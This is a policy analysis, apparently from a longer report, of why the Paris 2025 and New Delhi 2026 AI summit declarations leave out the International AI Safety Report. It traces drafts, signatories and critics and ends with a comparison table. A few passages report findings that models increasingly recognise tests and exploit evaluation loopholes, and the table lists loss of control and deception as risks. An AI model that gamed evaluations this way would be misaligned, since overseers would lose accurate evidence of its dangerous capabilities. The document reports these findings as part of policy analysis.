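The obvious place to mention the report was paragraph 5, on "Trust and Safety". In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They don't mention the report, although the Bletchley summit led to it and ministers in Seoul looked forward to its final version. They also don't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, each of which has its own section in the report's 2025 edition.

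The only scientific body the signatories name is the UN Panel, which the General Assembly created six months later. In paragraph 4, they reaffirm their commitment to start it and, in the same sentence, say they want to align governance efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". That sentence is about governance in general, and the signatories list many overlapping initiatives in paragraph 3, though some drafters may have thought a second scientific exercise was the kind of duplication to avoid. The Seoul leaders had also left the report out of their main text, but they named it in their annex, whereas the Paris Statement has no annex.

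The Paris Statement also omits the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds of severe risk, offering no proposals, account of progress or new deadline. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter that published a draft before the summit, pointed out this gap. The "voluntary commitments" in paragraph 5 are most naturally read as the safety pledges that companies made at Seoul, not the ministers' plan. France and India, which chaired the Paris summit, had both signed the plan, though letting it lapse broke no firm undertaking.

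Companies did more to keep their own promise from Seoul to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli writes that many had done so, but none presented its framework at the summit. The organisers had said beforehand that the summit would be a chance to "take stock" of such commitments. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the programme left out any follow-up from the companies.

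### The drafts

The omission predates the summit. The European Commission needed member states' approval to endorse the statement, so EU documents record much of the drafting. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to national delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted what it described as the final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

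Two versions from this period are public, and neither mentions the report. Transformer published one dated 30 January, the day after the report came out. The other is in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February.

| Version | The sentence that differs in paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 | Names the report? |
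|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, 30 January | Signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | Same as final | No |
| EU Council copy, 7 February | They "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as final | No |
| Final statement | They "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | – | No |

Oddly, the final wording of paragraph 4 appears in the older draft but not in the newer one. Either negotiators added the sentence about mapping and then removed it, or two versions were circulating at once. A summit working group on governance did the mapping. Its rapporteurs decided not to publish their review of existing initiatives because they could not verify what organisations had told them, which may have made the sentence harder to keep. The change had nothing to do with the report. Paragraph 5 stayed the same throughout,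 so last-minute bargaining in Paris cannot explain why the report is missing from it.

An earlier draft of the statement could have included a mention of the report that was later removed. According to the Council's note, delegations discussed the drafts of 14 and 21 January and could comment in writing, but the note does not reproduce those drafts. On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the organisers were scaling back their ambitions again. He listed human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance as the areas affected, but not safety science. He added that the UN had gained prominence in the drafts while the OECD had lost it.

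More likely, the organisers never planned to use the report in the statement. In November 2024 France sent other EU governments an outline of the summit, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). France hoped for agreement on governance "based on experts' recommendations", and gave the UN's advisory body on AI and the objectives of the Global Digital Compact as examples. It did not mention the interim report, which had been public for six months. This suggests that the French team was already looking to the UN for expertise, but the outline is not a draft of the statement, and someone may have later proposed naming the report.

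### Where the report did appear

The French government knew the report well. Guillaume Avrin, whose office coordinates France's national AI policy, sat on the advisory panel. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, wrote a foreword to Bengio's 2025 edition with Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary. They called it "a global reference point and a tool to inform policy on AI safety" and wrote that it "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the Paris summit. They also wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In the UK government's press release, Chappaz added that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest". This praise was much warmer than anything ministers wrote at Seoul. Less than two weeks after Chappaz gave it, her government hosted the Paris summit, whose statement left the report out.

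The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* alludes to the report in its description of the trusted AI track, one of the summit's five work tracks, under Guillaume Poupard. The track's approach was to provide three public goods: science, solutions and standards. The press kit says the Bletchley summit had "sparked an effort to establish the first", which was "a solid scientific consensus". This almost certainly refers to Bengio's report. The press kit then says that the time had come to develop open technical solutions and common standards. The organisers seem to have regarded the science as work already under way elsewhere, which Paris was supposed to build on. That division of labour was reasonable, but it was also a good reason to name the report in the statement.

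Other official documents do not refer to the report even indirectly. The governance working group met over seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, warned of a "race to the bottom" that would lose sight of "the fundamental requirements of safety". The co-chairs hoped that the group's work would be useful to the UN, but did not mention the report. In May 2025 France sent its EU partners a short follow-up note, *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2025), which called the summit a diplomatic and economic success and singled out one achievement, InvestAI, a European Commission plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment.

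The British trade association techUK gave the report more prominence than the summit's host did. Its *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists four outcomes and puts the report's publication first. The other three are Current AI (a public-interest AI initiative with an initial $400 million), a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact, and the Paris Statement. The report was not strictly an outcome of the summit, but the list reflects how people who followed the summit connected the two.

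Caroli describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the roughly 100 side events that accompanied the Paris summit over ten days. On the summit's second day, he presented the report at a conference on AI evaluation run by Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, with partners including Microsoft. He told the audience that the report's purpose was "not of political nature".

The report had a much smaller part in the official event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of it was "relegated to a back room". He says participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. His wording reflects his disappointment with the summit, but Caroli also reports that people discussed safety at length in Paris, mostly away from the leaders. At Seoul, the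 official programme had included an instruction for ministers to draw on the interim report in their session.

A less sympathetic summary of the summit appears in the online library of AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency. It calls the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, "which looked to tools not rules". This contrast is unfair to the report, which has a chapter on technical methods for managing risk. The summary's complaint about length is harder to dismiss, since the main text runs to more than 200 pages. It mentions that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read").

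### What France wanted from the summit

France planned a different kind of event from Bletchley. Its November 2024 outline lists five topics: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The main results were to come in three areas: a platform to help more countries build and use AI, environmental sustainability, and clearer global governance. Safety came under trust, which was not one of the three. The Paris Statement follows these priorities closely. It includes a public-interest AI platform, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a long paragraph on governance.

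Investment was the other aim. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France and advertised the country's nuclear electricity to investors with the line "plug, baby, plug", as Euronews (2025) reported. According to Caroli, Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. But he did not want to do away with regulation, and told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

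The organisers justified the broader agenda mainly by pointing to who had been left out of international AI initiatives. Only seven countries took part in all the major ones, according to the press kit, and 119 took part in none. The UK had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Before the summit, the French team consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and more than 700 people joined its working groups. The French government wanted AI governance to include everyone, so a UN scientific panel was a more natural choice to name in the statement than a report whose panel members came from 30 countries.

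Some French officials also thought earlier summits had focused on the wrong risks. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Her position is hard to reconcile with the foreword Chappaz had signed, and it goes further than the interim report, which had found experts divided. Not everyone in the government shared her view. A memo the French Foreign Ministry published after the summit refers to the need to anticipate "the most extreme risks" as well as already visible harms such as deepfake fraud.

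### The United States and the United Kingdom refuse to sign

US Vice President JD Vance rejected the idea of a summit about safety. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, he told the leaders, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The BBC reported that he said pro-growth policies should come first. He criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and asked Europeans to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation", as eWeek reported. His main argument against safety regulation was that it can protect large companies from competition. According to eTrade for all, he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. This is a serious objection to some regulation, but it does not apply to the report, which proposes none.

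The United States reportedly refused to sign because of the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A commentary in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* similarly suggests that some people might see "ideological bias" in the calls for inclusive AI and following international frameworks. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN.

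The statement's text gives little support for the idea that France left the report out to please Washington. France might have had that motive if *The Times* was right, since loss of control is one of the report's subjects. But the organisers kept the mention of the UN and a passage on energy and the environment, so they were not rewriting the statement to meet American demands. They would also have had to make the concession within ten days of Donald Trump taking office on 20 January, because the draft of 30 January already lacked any mention of the report or of existential risk.

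The UK's refusal is more surprising, because the report had been its own initiative. Two ministers commented on the refusal, and neither complained that the report was missing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Lord Vallance (2025) said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address harder questions about national security. On the day of the refusal, another minister said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", according to MLex's *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

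Some observers suspected that the UK had other motives for refusing to sign. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans did not sign, the UK "should strongly consider also declining". The eTrade for all commentary attributes the refusal to the UK's disappointment that Paris had sidelined safety. Vallance's point about national security fits that explanation fairly well, but the UK may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on AI safety by refusing.

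The list of signatories published with the statement has 57 countries, once a repeated entry for Estonia is removed, and 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. Caroli counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The published list includes 24 of the 30 countries that had nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and all three international organisations that had done so. China is among the 24, though it had not signed the Seoul statement that named the report. The six missing panel countries are the US, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but he does not name them.

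Most of the governments that supported the report accepted a statement that did not mention it. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had looked forward to the final version at Seoul, 21 signed in Paris. They could have signed without changing their minds about the science, because they could support the report through their nominees and still think a mention was not worth a dispute with the host.

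### The critics and the case for a broader agenda

Critics objected to the whole statement more than to the missing report. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, complained of a lack of tools to hold companies accountable for harm, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration not strong enough says Ada Lovelace* (2025). The institute's criticism matters because the organisers had presented the summit as a turn towards harms people already face.

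In recommendations addressed to Macron and Bouverot on 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, thanked them for hosting the summit and emphasising action, and said the summit would build on the progress made at Bletchley and Seoul. After seeing the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious, the institute urged countries not to sign. It objected to how little action the text contained, rather than to France's choice of action over discussion.

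A few critics did bring up the report. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found it telling in *The Paris Summit* that the declaration included no substantial commitments on safety "despite the publication" of the finished report. Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, remarked in the slides *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement "doesn't even mention" the report. The think tank expected more from the report than Bengio's brief allowed, while Knott's criticism is narrower and harder to answer.

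Others saw progress. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that had helped run the public consultation before the summit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he also wanted stronger international work on systemic risks. The fullest defence, a commentary from eTrade for all, argues that Bletchley had concentrated on speculative, long-term dangers, and that Paris turned governments' attention to jobs, market concentration and the public good, which affect far more people now. Developing countries in particular had good reason to care more about access to AI than about the behaviour of models built elsewhere.

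The number of countries involved also made it difficult to agree on a strong text. Jessica Galissaire told Euronews that when so many countries draft something together, the search for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement". Of the 57 countries on the published list, 33 had no nominee on the report's panel, and most of those 33 had never signed anything that mentioned the report.

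These are good reasons for a broader summit and a cautious statement, but they do not fully explain why the statement does not mention the report. The 2025 edition had chapters on jobs, market concentration and the environment, so it was relevant to the agenda France preferred. The drafters could also have reused the ministers' neutral wording from Seoul without committing anyone to the findings or changing the rest of the statement.

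## New Delhi 2026: the report is presented at the summit but not in its declaration

Governments mentioned neither the report nor any earlier summit in the New Delhi Declaration, though a year before, in Paris, they had at least commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The declaration's official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of endorsers, does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". The 2026 edition of the report had come out about two weeks earlier, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, had written one of its forewords.

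### What the governments noted instead

The signatories came closest to the report's subject in a section on secure and trusted AI, where they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Governments had commissioned the report for much the same purpose, so this would have been a natural place to mention it. The wording is very cautious. "Potential" leaves open whether AI raises any security problems, and "security aspects" could mean protecting AI systems from attackers, protecting people from those who misuse AI, or both. In the same sentence, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". At Bletchley, by contrast, governments had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

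Most of the declaration deals with initiatives from the summit's seven areas of work, which India called chakras.

| Area | Initiative | What the signatories did | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Took note of it | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Took note of it | Helping countries copy and scale up successful uses of AI |
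| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Recognised its development | Collecting technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Took note of it | Pooling research capabilities across regions |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform | Took note of its development | Exchanging knowledge about using AI for social empowerment |
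| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Took note of them | Preparing workers for an economy that uses AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognised that the principles would guide them; took note of the playbook | Energy-efficient and resilient AI systems |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration. The signatories "take note of" most of the initiatives, a neutral phrase they could also have used for the report.

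The Trusted AI Commons is the initiative closest to the report's subject. It is a shared collection that "all can access and adapt to their contexts", so a regulator without its own testing institute could, for example, take a benchmark and adapt the questions to a local language. The report instead assesses how well such tools work. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Anyone borrowing a benchmark needs to know this, so the drafters had a practical reason to mention the report alongside the Commons. The guidance note and the playbooks are separate documents. Even if one of them cites the report, the governments only recognised or took note of them and did not adopt their contents.

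The report's omission from the New Delhi declaration is weaker evidence about its standing than its omission in Paris, where the signatories named many other organisations and initiatives. In New Delhi, the signatories wrote that they would act "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" but named none of them, not even the UN or the OECD, both of which the Paris Statement had mentioned. They also did not mention the new UN Panel, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said on 20 February aimed to "make human control a technical reality", as SpaceDaily reported.

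### A text settled before the summit opened

The earliest public draft is in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February. It does not mention the report and is almost identical to the final text. The drafters later corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity", tidied spelling and punctuation, and replaced a placeholder with the list of endorsers. The Council sent delegations the same text again on 13 February, three days before the summit opened. The negotiators did not reopen the text, so nothing that Bengio or anyone else said in New Delhi could have led to a mention of the report.

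The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. The negotiations were probably short, at least for the EU. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records a Council document of 15 January in which the European Commission said it intended to begin talks on a declaration. A Council working party was due to discuss this on 22 January. The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, between that meeting and the revised draft.

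In those weeks, a government could have proposed naming the report and been refused. But the final text names no existing body, so the drafters may have had a general rule against such references or may have removed them all at once. The publication date does not explain the omission well, because leaders at Seoul had named the full report eight months before it existed.

### Who endorsed it

India's government expected to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but delayed it by a day to gather more signatories. "We are just trying to maximize the number," Vaishnaw said that Friday, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. He already had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration had 88 signatories by Saturday, including two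 international organisations and 86 countries. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has since grown to 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

Of the 29 countries that nominated a member of the report's 2026 advisory panel, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are among the 90 countries. The UN and the OECD also nominate panel members and both signed in Paris, but neither is on the list. As in Paris, nearly all the governments that supported the report accepted a summit text that left it out.

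The UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement in 2025, which it said was too weak on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer on both subjects, with no section on governance and only two short paragraphs on security. Either the UK's priorities had changed, or it also had other reasons for refusing in 2025. The second possibility fits the suspicion at the time that the UK did not want to sign without the US, which did endorse the New Delhi declaration.

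### Where people discussed the report

The report's supporters had expected it to feature at the summit. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that it would be "showcased" there. According to the launch press release, carried by Vietnam Investment Review (2026), the findings would inform the discussions. More modestly, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that he did not expect treaties, but that "international coordination can be informal" and that summits help it happen. By that standard, the conversations in New Delhi mattered at least as much as the declaration.

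Like Clara Chappaz, who co-wrote a foreword before the Paris summit, Vaishnaw was a minister of the host country who praised the report shortly before the host's declaration omitted it. In his foreword, he wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. He also singled out some of the report's more technical material, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain capability. None of this is in the declaration. Vaishnaw described India as having "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts", so the Indian government did not consider the subject irrelevant to its summit.

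The fullest public discussion of the report was an hour-long session on the morning of 20 February, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio spoke with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office, and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated.

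Bengio said the biggest change since 2025 was the growing autonomy of AI agents. A person using a chatbot normally reads each answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may work for hours or days with access to passwords and the internet, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. He added that agents had begun to interact with one another and that the early signs were concerning. Beaumont was watching cyberattacks most closely. He said models could already help at many stages of an attack but were not yet carrying out whole attacks on their own.

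Teo compared AI to aviation to explain why a small country that builds no leading models should care about such findings. Singapore makes no aircraft, but its airport depends on other people building, maintaining and directing them safely. She also warned that if discussions among South-East Asian governments ignored the dangers already on ministers' minds, the subject could seem "too theoretical" and the governments might lose interest. Almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images. Singapore had passed a law requiring online services to remove such images once notified. The 2026 edition covers AI-generated sexual images in its first section on risks, so it addresses a concern these governments already had.

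Nelson said that she had called at Bletchley for new democratic institutions to deal with AI, and that the report had become one. She said its job was to establish a "ground truth", and she hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". Bengio wondered whether scientists should also set out policy options.

The session had some official weight because a serving minister and the head of a government institute took part. But Nelson and Tiedrich were senior advisers to the report, and Beaumont's institute helps run its secretariat, so Teo was the only speaker with no role in producing it, though her government had a nominee on the panel. The session had no formal connection to the declaration because delegations already had the final wording.

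The report was also discussed further from the official negotiations, including at an event hosted by the Canadian Embassy rather than the Indian government. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bengio could not get there because police had closed roads for visiting dignitaries, and that he gave his address over a blurry video link after 45 minutes at a roadblock. He had changed his route so as not to miss a dinner with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, which he did reach. Bengio evidently had access to senior politicians in New Delhi, even though the summit declaration did not include his report.

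AI Safety Connect, which also held a day of discussions in New Delhi, is a private initiative co-founded by Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a Paris startup called PRISM Eval. According to Axios (2025), policymakers from Finland, India and Singapore spoke at the event it held during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, but no US officials did. Miailhe said he wanted Washington to be "more publicly supportive".

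### The United States leaves the panel and endorses the declaration

The United States chose not to back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out on 3 February, saying that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one. Governments do not literally sign the report, but the US had no nominee on the 2026 advisory panel.

The change of president in January 2025 did not immediately end American participation. The panel list that Bengio's secretariat updated on 4 July 2025 still names a US member, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the number of countries on the panel at 30, which is right only if it includes the United States. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,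 Clare and Prunkl, 2026) put it at 29. The US therefore probably left between October and February, unless the October figure was out of date.

The US government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. American officials had commented on drafts and may have objected to something in the text. The decision could also have been part of a broader US withdrawal from international bodies, which included leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Bengio did not say which it was.

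The report lost little expertise as a result. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other American universities helped write it, and several American AI companies again reviewed it. The more serious loss is that the US government, which has the most authority over the leading AI companies, no longer has a panel member to promote the findings in Washington.

Less than three weeks after the report came out, the US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, had told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). He argued that people would not benefit from AI if "bureaucracies and centralized control" governed its use. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact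 Summit* (2026) proposes instead that other countries build their own AI services on American technology, and offers them new financing and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

Kratsios's speech and the American endorsement are compatible. The signatories created no authority with power over anyone, promised to respect national sovereignty and praised voluntary measures led by industry. They also called for wider adoption of AI, and Kratsios had urged developing countries to adopt it faster in health care, education and agriculture. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official took a similar position that June, opposing global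 standards but seeing "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues.

The European Commission read the same declaration very differently. Its *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published on the day Kratsios spoke, said that the EU's endorsement reaffirmed a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The declaration's wording was loose enough for the EU to endorse it as a step towards global governance and for the United States to endorse it while rejecting that idea.

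The US endorsed the declaration but withheld support from the report. The report concentrates on dangers, which the declaration does not name, and that difference may have mattered to the administration. A refusal to cooperate on anything cannot explain the decision, because the US joined other governments in endorsing the declaration. Opposition to global governance is not a sufficient explanation either, because the report imposes no rules and recommends no policy. Nor is the decision evidence that American officials thought the science was wrong.

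It also does not show that India left out the report to secure the American endorsement. India had a plausible motive, since it wanted as many endorsements as possible and the US had refused to sign in Paris. It also had time to act on that motive, because Bengio confirmed the American decision a week before the date of the revised draft. Direct evidence would have to come from an earlier draft or from someone who took part in the talks. Other governments had their own calculations. China kept its nominee on the panel and endorsed the declaration, although Perrigo describes it as "all but absent" from the summit, which coincided with the Chinese New Year.

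### India's case for a development agenda

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of the summits, and it wanted to discuss what AI could do for people who did not yet have it. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning "welfare for all, happiness of all", which was also the summit's slogan. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing startup, told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have chosen that slogan, and that she liked how it made happiness and welfare respectable to discuss.

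The International AI Safety Report contains good evidence for India's concern about access. It estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. A government could reasonably conclude from these figures that access was the more urgent problem. The Indian drafters could have cited them to support their own agenda without making the summit about safety.

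In his foreword, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. This argument is sound. For example, a health ministry that lacks the resources to test a diagnostic model in its patients' languages has a safety problem. The declaration includes his point about resources but not the one about safety.

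Lele and Pradhan (2026) made a related argument in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, written for the Manohar Parrikar Institute, a defence think tank funded by the Indian government. They saw the summits as moving from declarations of principle towards implementation, and favoured voluntary mechanisms with some form of accountability. They also wanted outcomes that India could carry out at home and that served its strategic interests. The declaration includes voluntary mechanisms but does not specify who would check whether anyone uses them.

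The report had also become a slightly worse match for the summit's agenda. India made energy efficiency one of its seven themes, but the narrower 2026 edition no longer covered environmental effects. It still had a section on labour markets, which was relevant to India's plans for retraining workers.

### The critics

Critics of the summit mostly complained that governments had promised too little, and a sentence about the report would have answered few of their complaints. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. She thought its broad support, especially the American endorsement, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She was right about the promises, but her inference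 about industry is less secure, because a declaration that requires nothing of its signatories will attract many of them whatever companies think of it.

A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argued in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original idea of a safety summit had been diluted. They described each summit as a struggle between the host's ambitions, political realities and the AI industry. The week in New Delhi supports their account. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, according to Nolan, and Perrigo thought the summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The companies' voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, did not openly refer to earlier summits' work on risk.

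Amnesty International objected on human rights grounds that the summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and technology companies, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Its examples were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated decisions about welfare payments, and it wanted governments to control them through enforceable rules. Bengio's team could not have recommended such rules, and the narrower 2026 edition focuses less on these uses of AI than on the most capable general-purpose systems.

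The International AI Safety Report could have helped on employment, because it examines the possibility that some workers might lose their jobs. The signatories wrote about training workers for an AI-driven economy but did not mention that possibility. India's large technology workforce is exposed to the coding tools that visiting executives were promoting. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations".

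Some observers doubted that any declaration would have made much difference. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, told Perrigo that a full global consensus on governing AI was "a far cry from reality", and that the real difficulty was giving countries and companies a reason to negotiate at all. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that other governments have little leverage because companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. If he is right, an American nominee on the report's panel would have helped Bengio more than a mention in a declaration backed by 90 countries.

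## Report findings that appear in summit texts and company commitments without attribution

Governments can repeat the International AI Safety Report's findings without naming it, and a search for its title would miss these cases. The table compares each edition's main findings on eight subjects with what governments wrote at the summit that followed. Numbers in brackets are paragraph numbers, except for the New Delhi Declaration, which has none and is cited by heading. For Seoul, the table uses the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) because it covers risks in more detail than the leaders' text.

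| Subject | Interim report and Seoul | 2025 edition and Paris | 2026 edition and New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Report: no clear evidence that AI helps more than the internet; chemical weapons not assessed. Text: a possible severe risk (1.3) | Report: some ability to give instructions for known weapons. Text: nothing | Report: several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices. Text: nothing |
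| Cyberattacks | Report: AI can automate simple attacks but not sophisticated ones. Text: only attacks on AI models themselves (1.2) | Report: AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity. Text: nothing | Report: criminals and state-backed groups use AI in attacks. Text: "security in AI systems" (Secure and Trusted AI) |
| Loss of control and deception | Report: no significant risk from current models; experts split on the future. Text: a possible severe risk (1.4) | Report: current models not capable of it; experts still split. Text: nothing | Report: current models not capable of it, but improving in relevant skills. Text: nothing |
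| Weak evaluation methods | Report: tests often miss hazards. Text: governments to share test data and write testing guidelines (1.6) | Report: tests still miss hazards. Text: support for audit projects (3) | Report: models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes. Text: shared tools and benchmarks (Secure and Trusted AI) |
| Jobs | Report: many people could lose their jobs, though new ones may make up for it. Text: retraining (2.4) | Report: much the same. Text: observatories to study the effects (3) | Report: no overall effect yet; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. Text: skills and retraining (Human Capital) |
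| Energy use | Report: rising quickly. Text: developers to consider their footprint (2.4) | Report: still rising quickly. Text: an energy observatory (3) | Report: outside its narrower scope. Text: "growing demands" on energy (Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency) |
| Market concentration | Report: few companies can build leading models, so failures could spread. Text: nothing | Report: much the same. Text: a priority to avoid it (3) | Report: no section of its own, but a warning about reliance on a few models. Text: nothing |
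| Unequal access to AI | Report: research concentrated in a few Western countries and China. Text: bridging divides (3.2) | Report: much the same. Text: reducing digital divides (2, 3) | Report: very uneven adoption between regions. Text: affordable access (Democratizing AI Resources) |

### Weapons and human oversight at Seoul

The closest matches are in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of the Seoul ministers' statement, where they gave two examples of a severe risk from a frontier model. The example in 1.3 is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.

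The interim report described two ways AI might contribute to a biological attack. AI could give more people the necessary knowledge or help experts design something worse than existing pathogens. The few studies available did not clearly show that a model helped more than an internet search. Even with the knowledge, an attacker would still have to make the pathogen, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, and existing studies had not tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work. The report concluded that current models posed no clear threat in biology but that future threats were hard to rule out.

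The ministers' wording fits this conclusion reasonably well, since they wrote of a "potential" capability and of risks that "could" arise. But two details in 1.3 point to another source, and arms control officials could have written it without reading the report. The ministers included chemical weapons, which the interim report had explicitly left out because there was too little research. They also used the phrases "non-state actors" and "means of delivery", which are standard language in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, a 2004 measure to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. They cite that resolution in the same paragraph.

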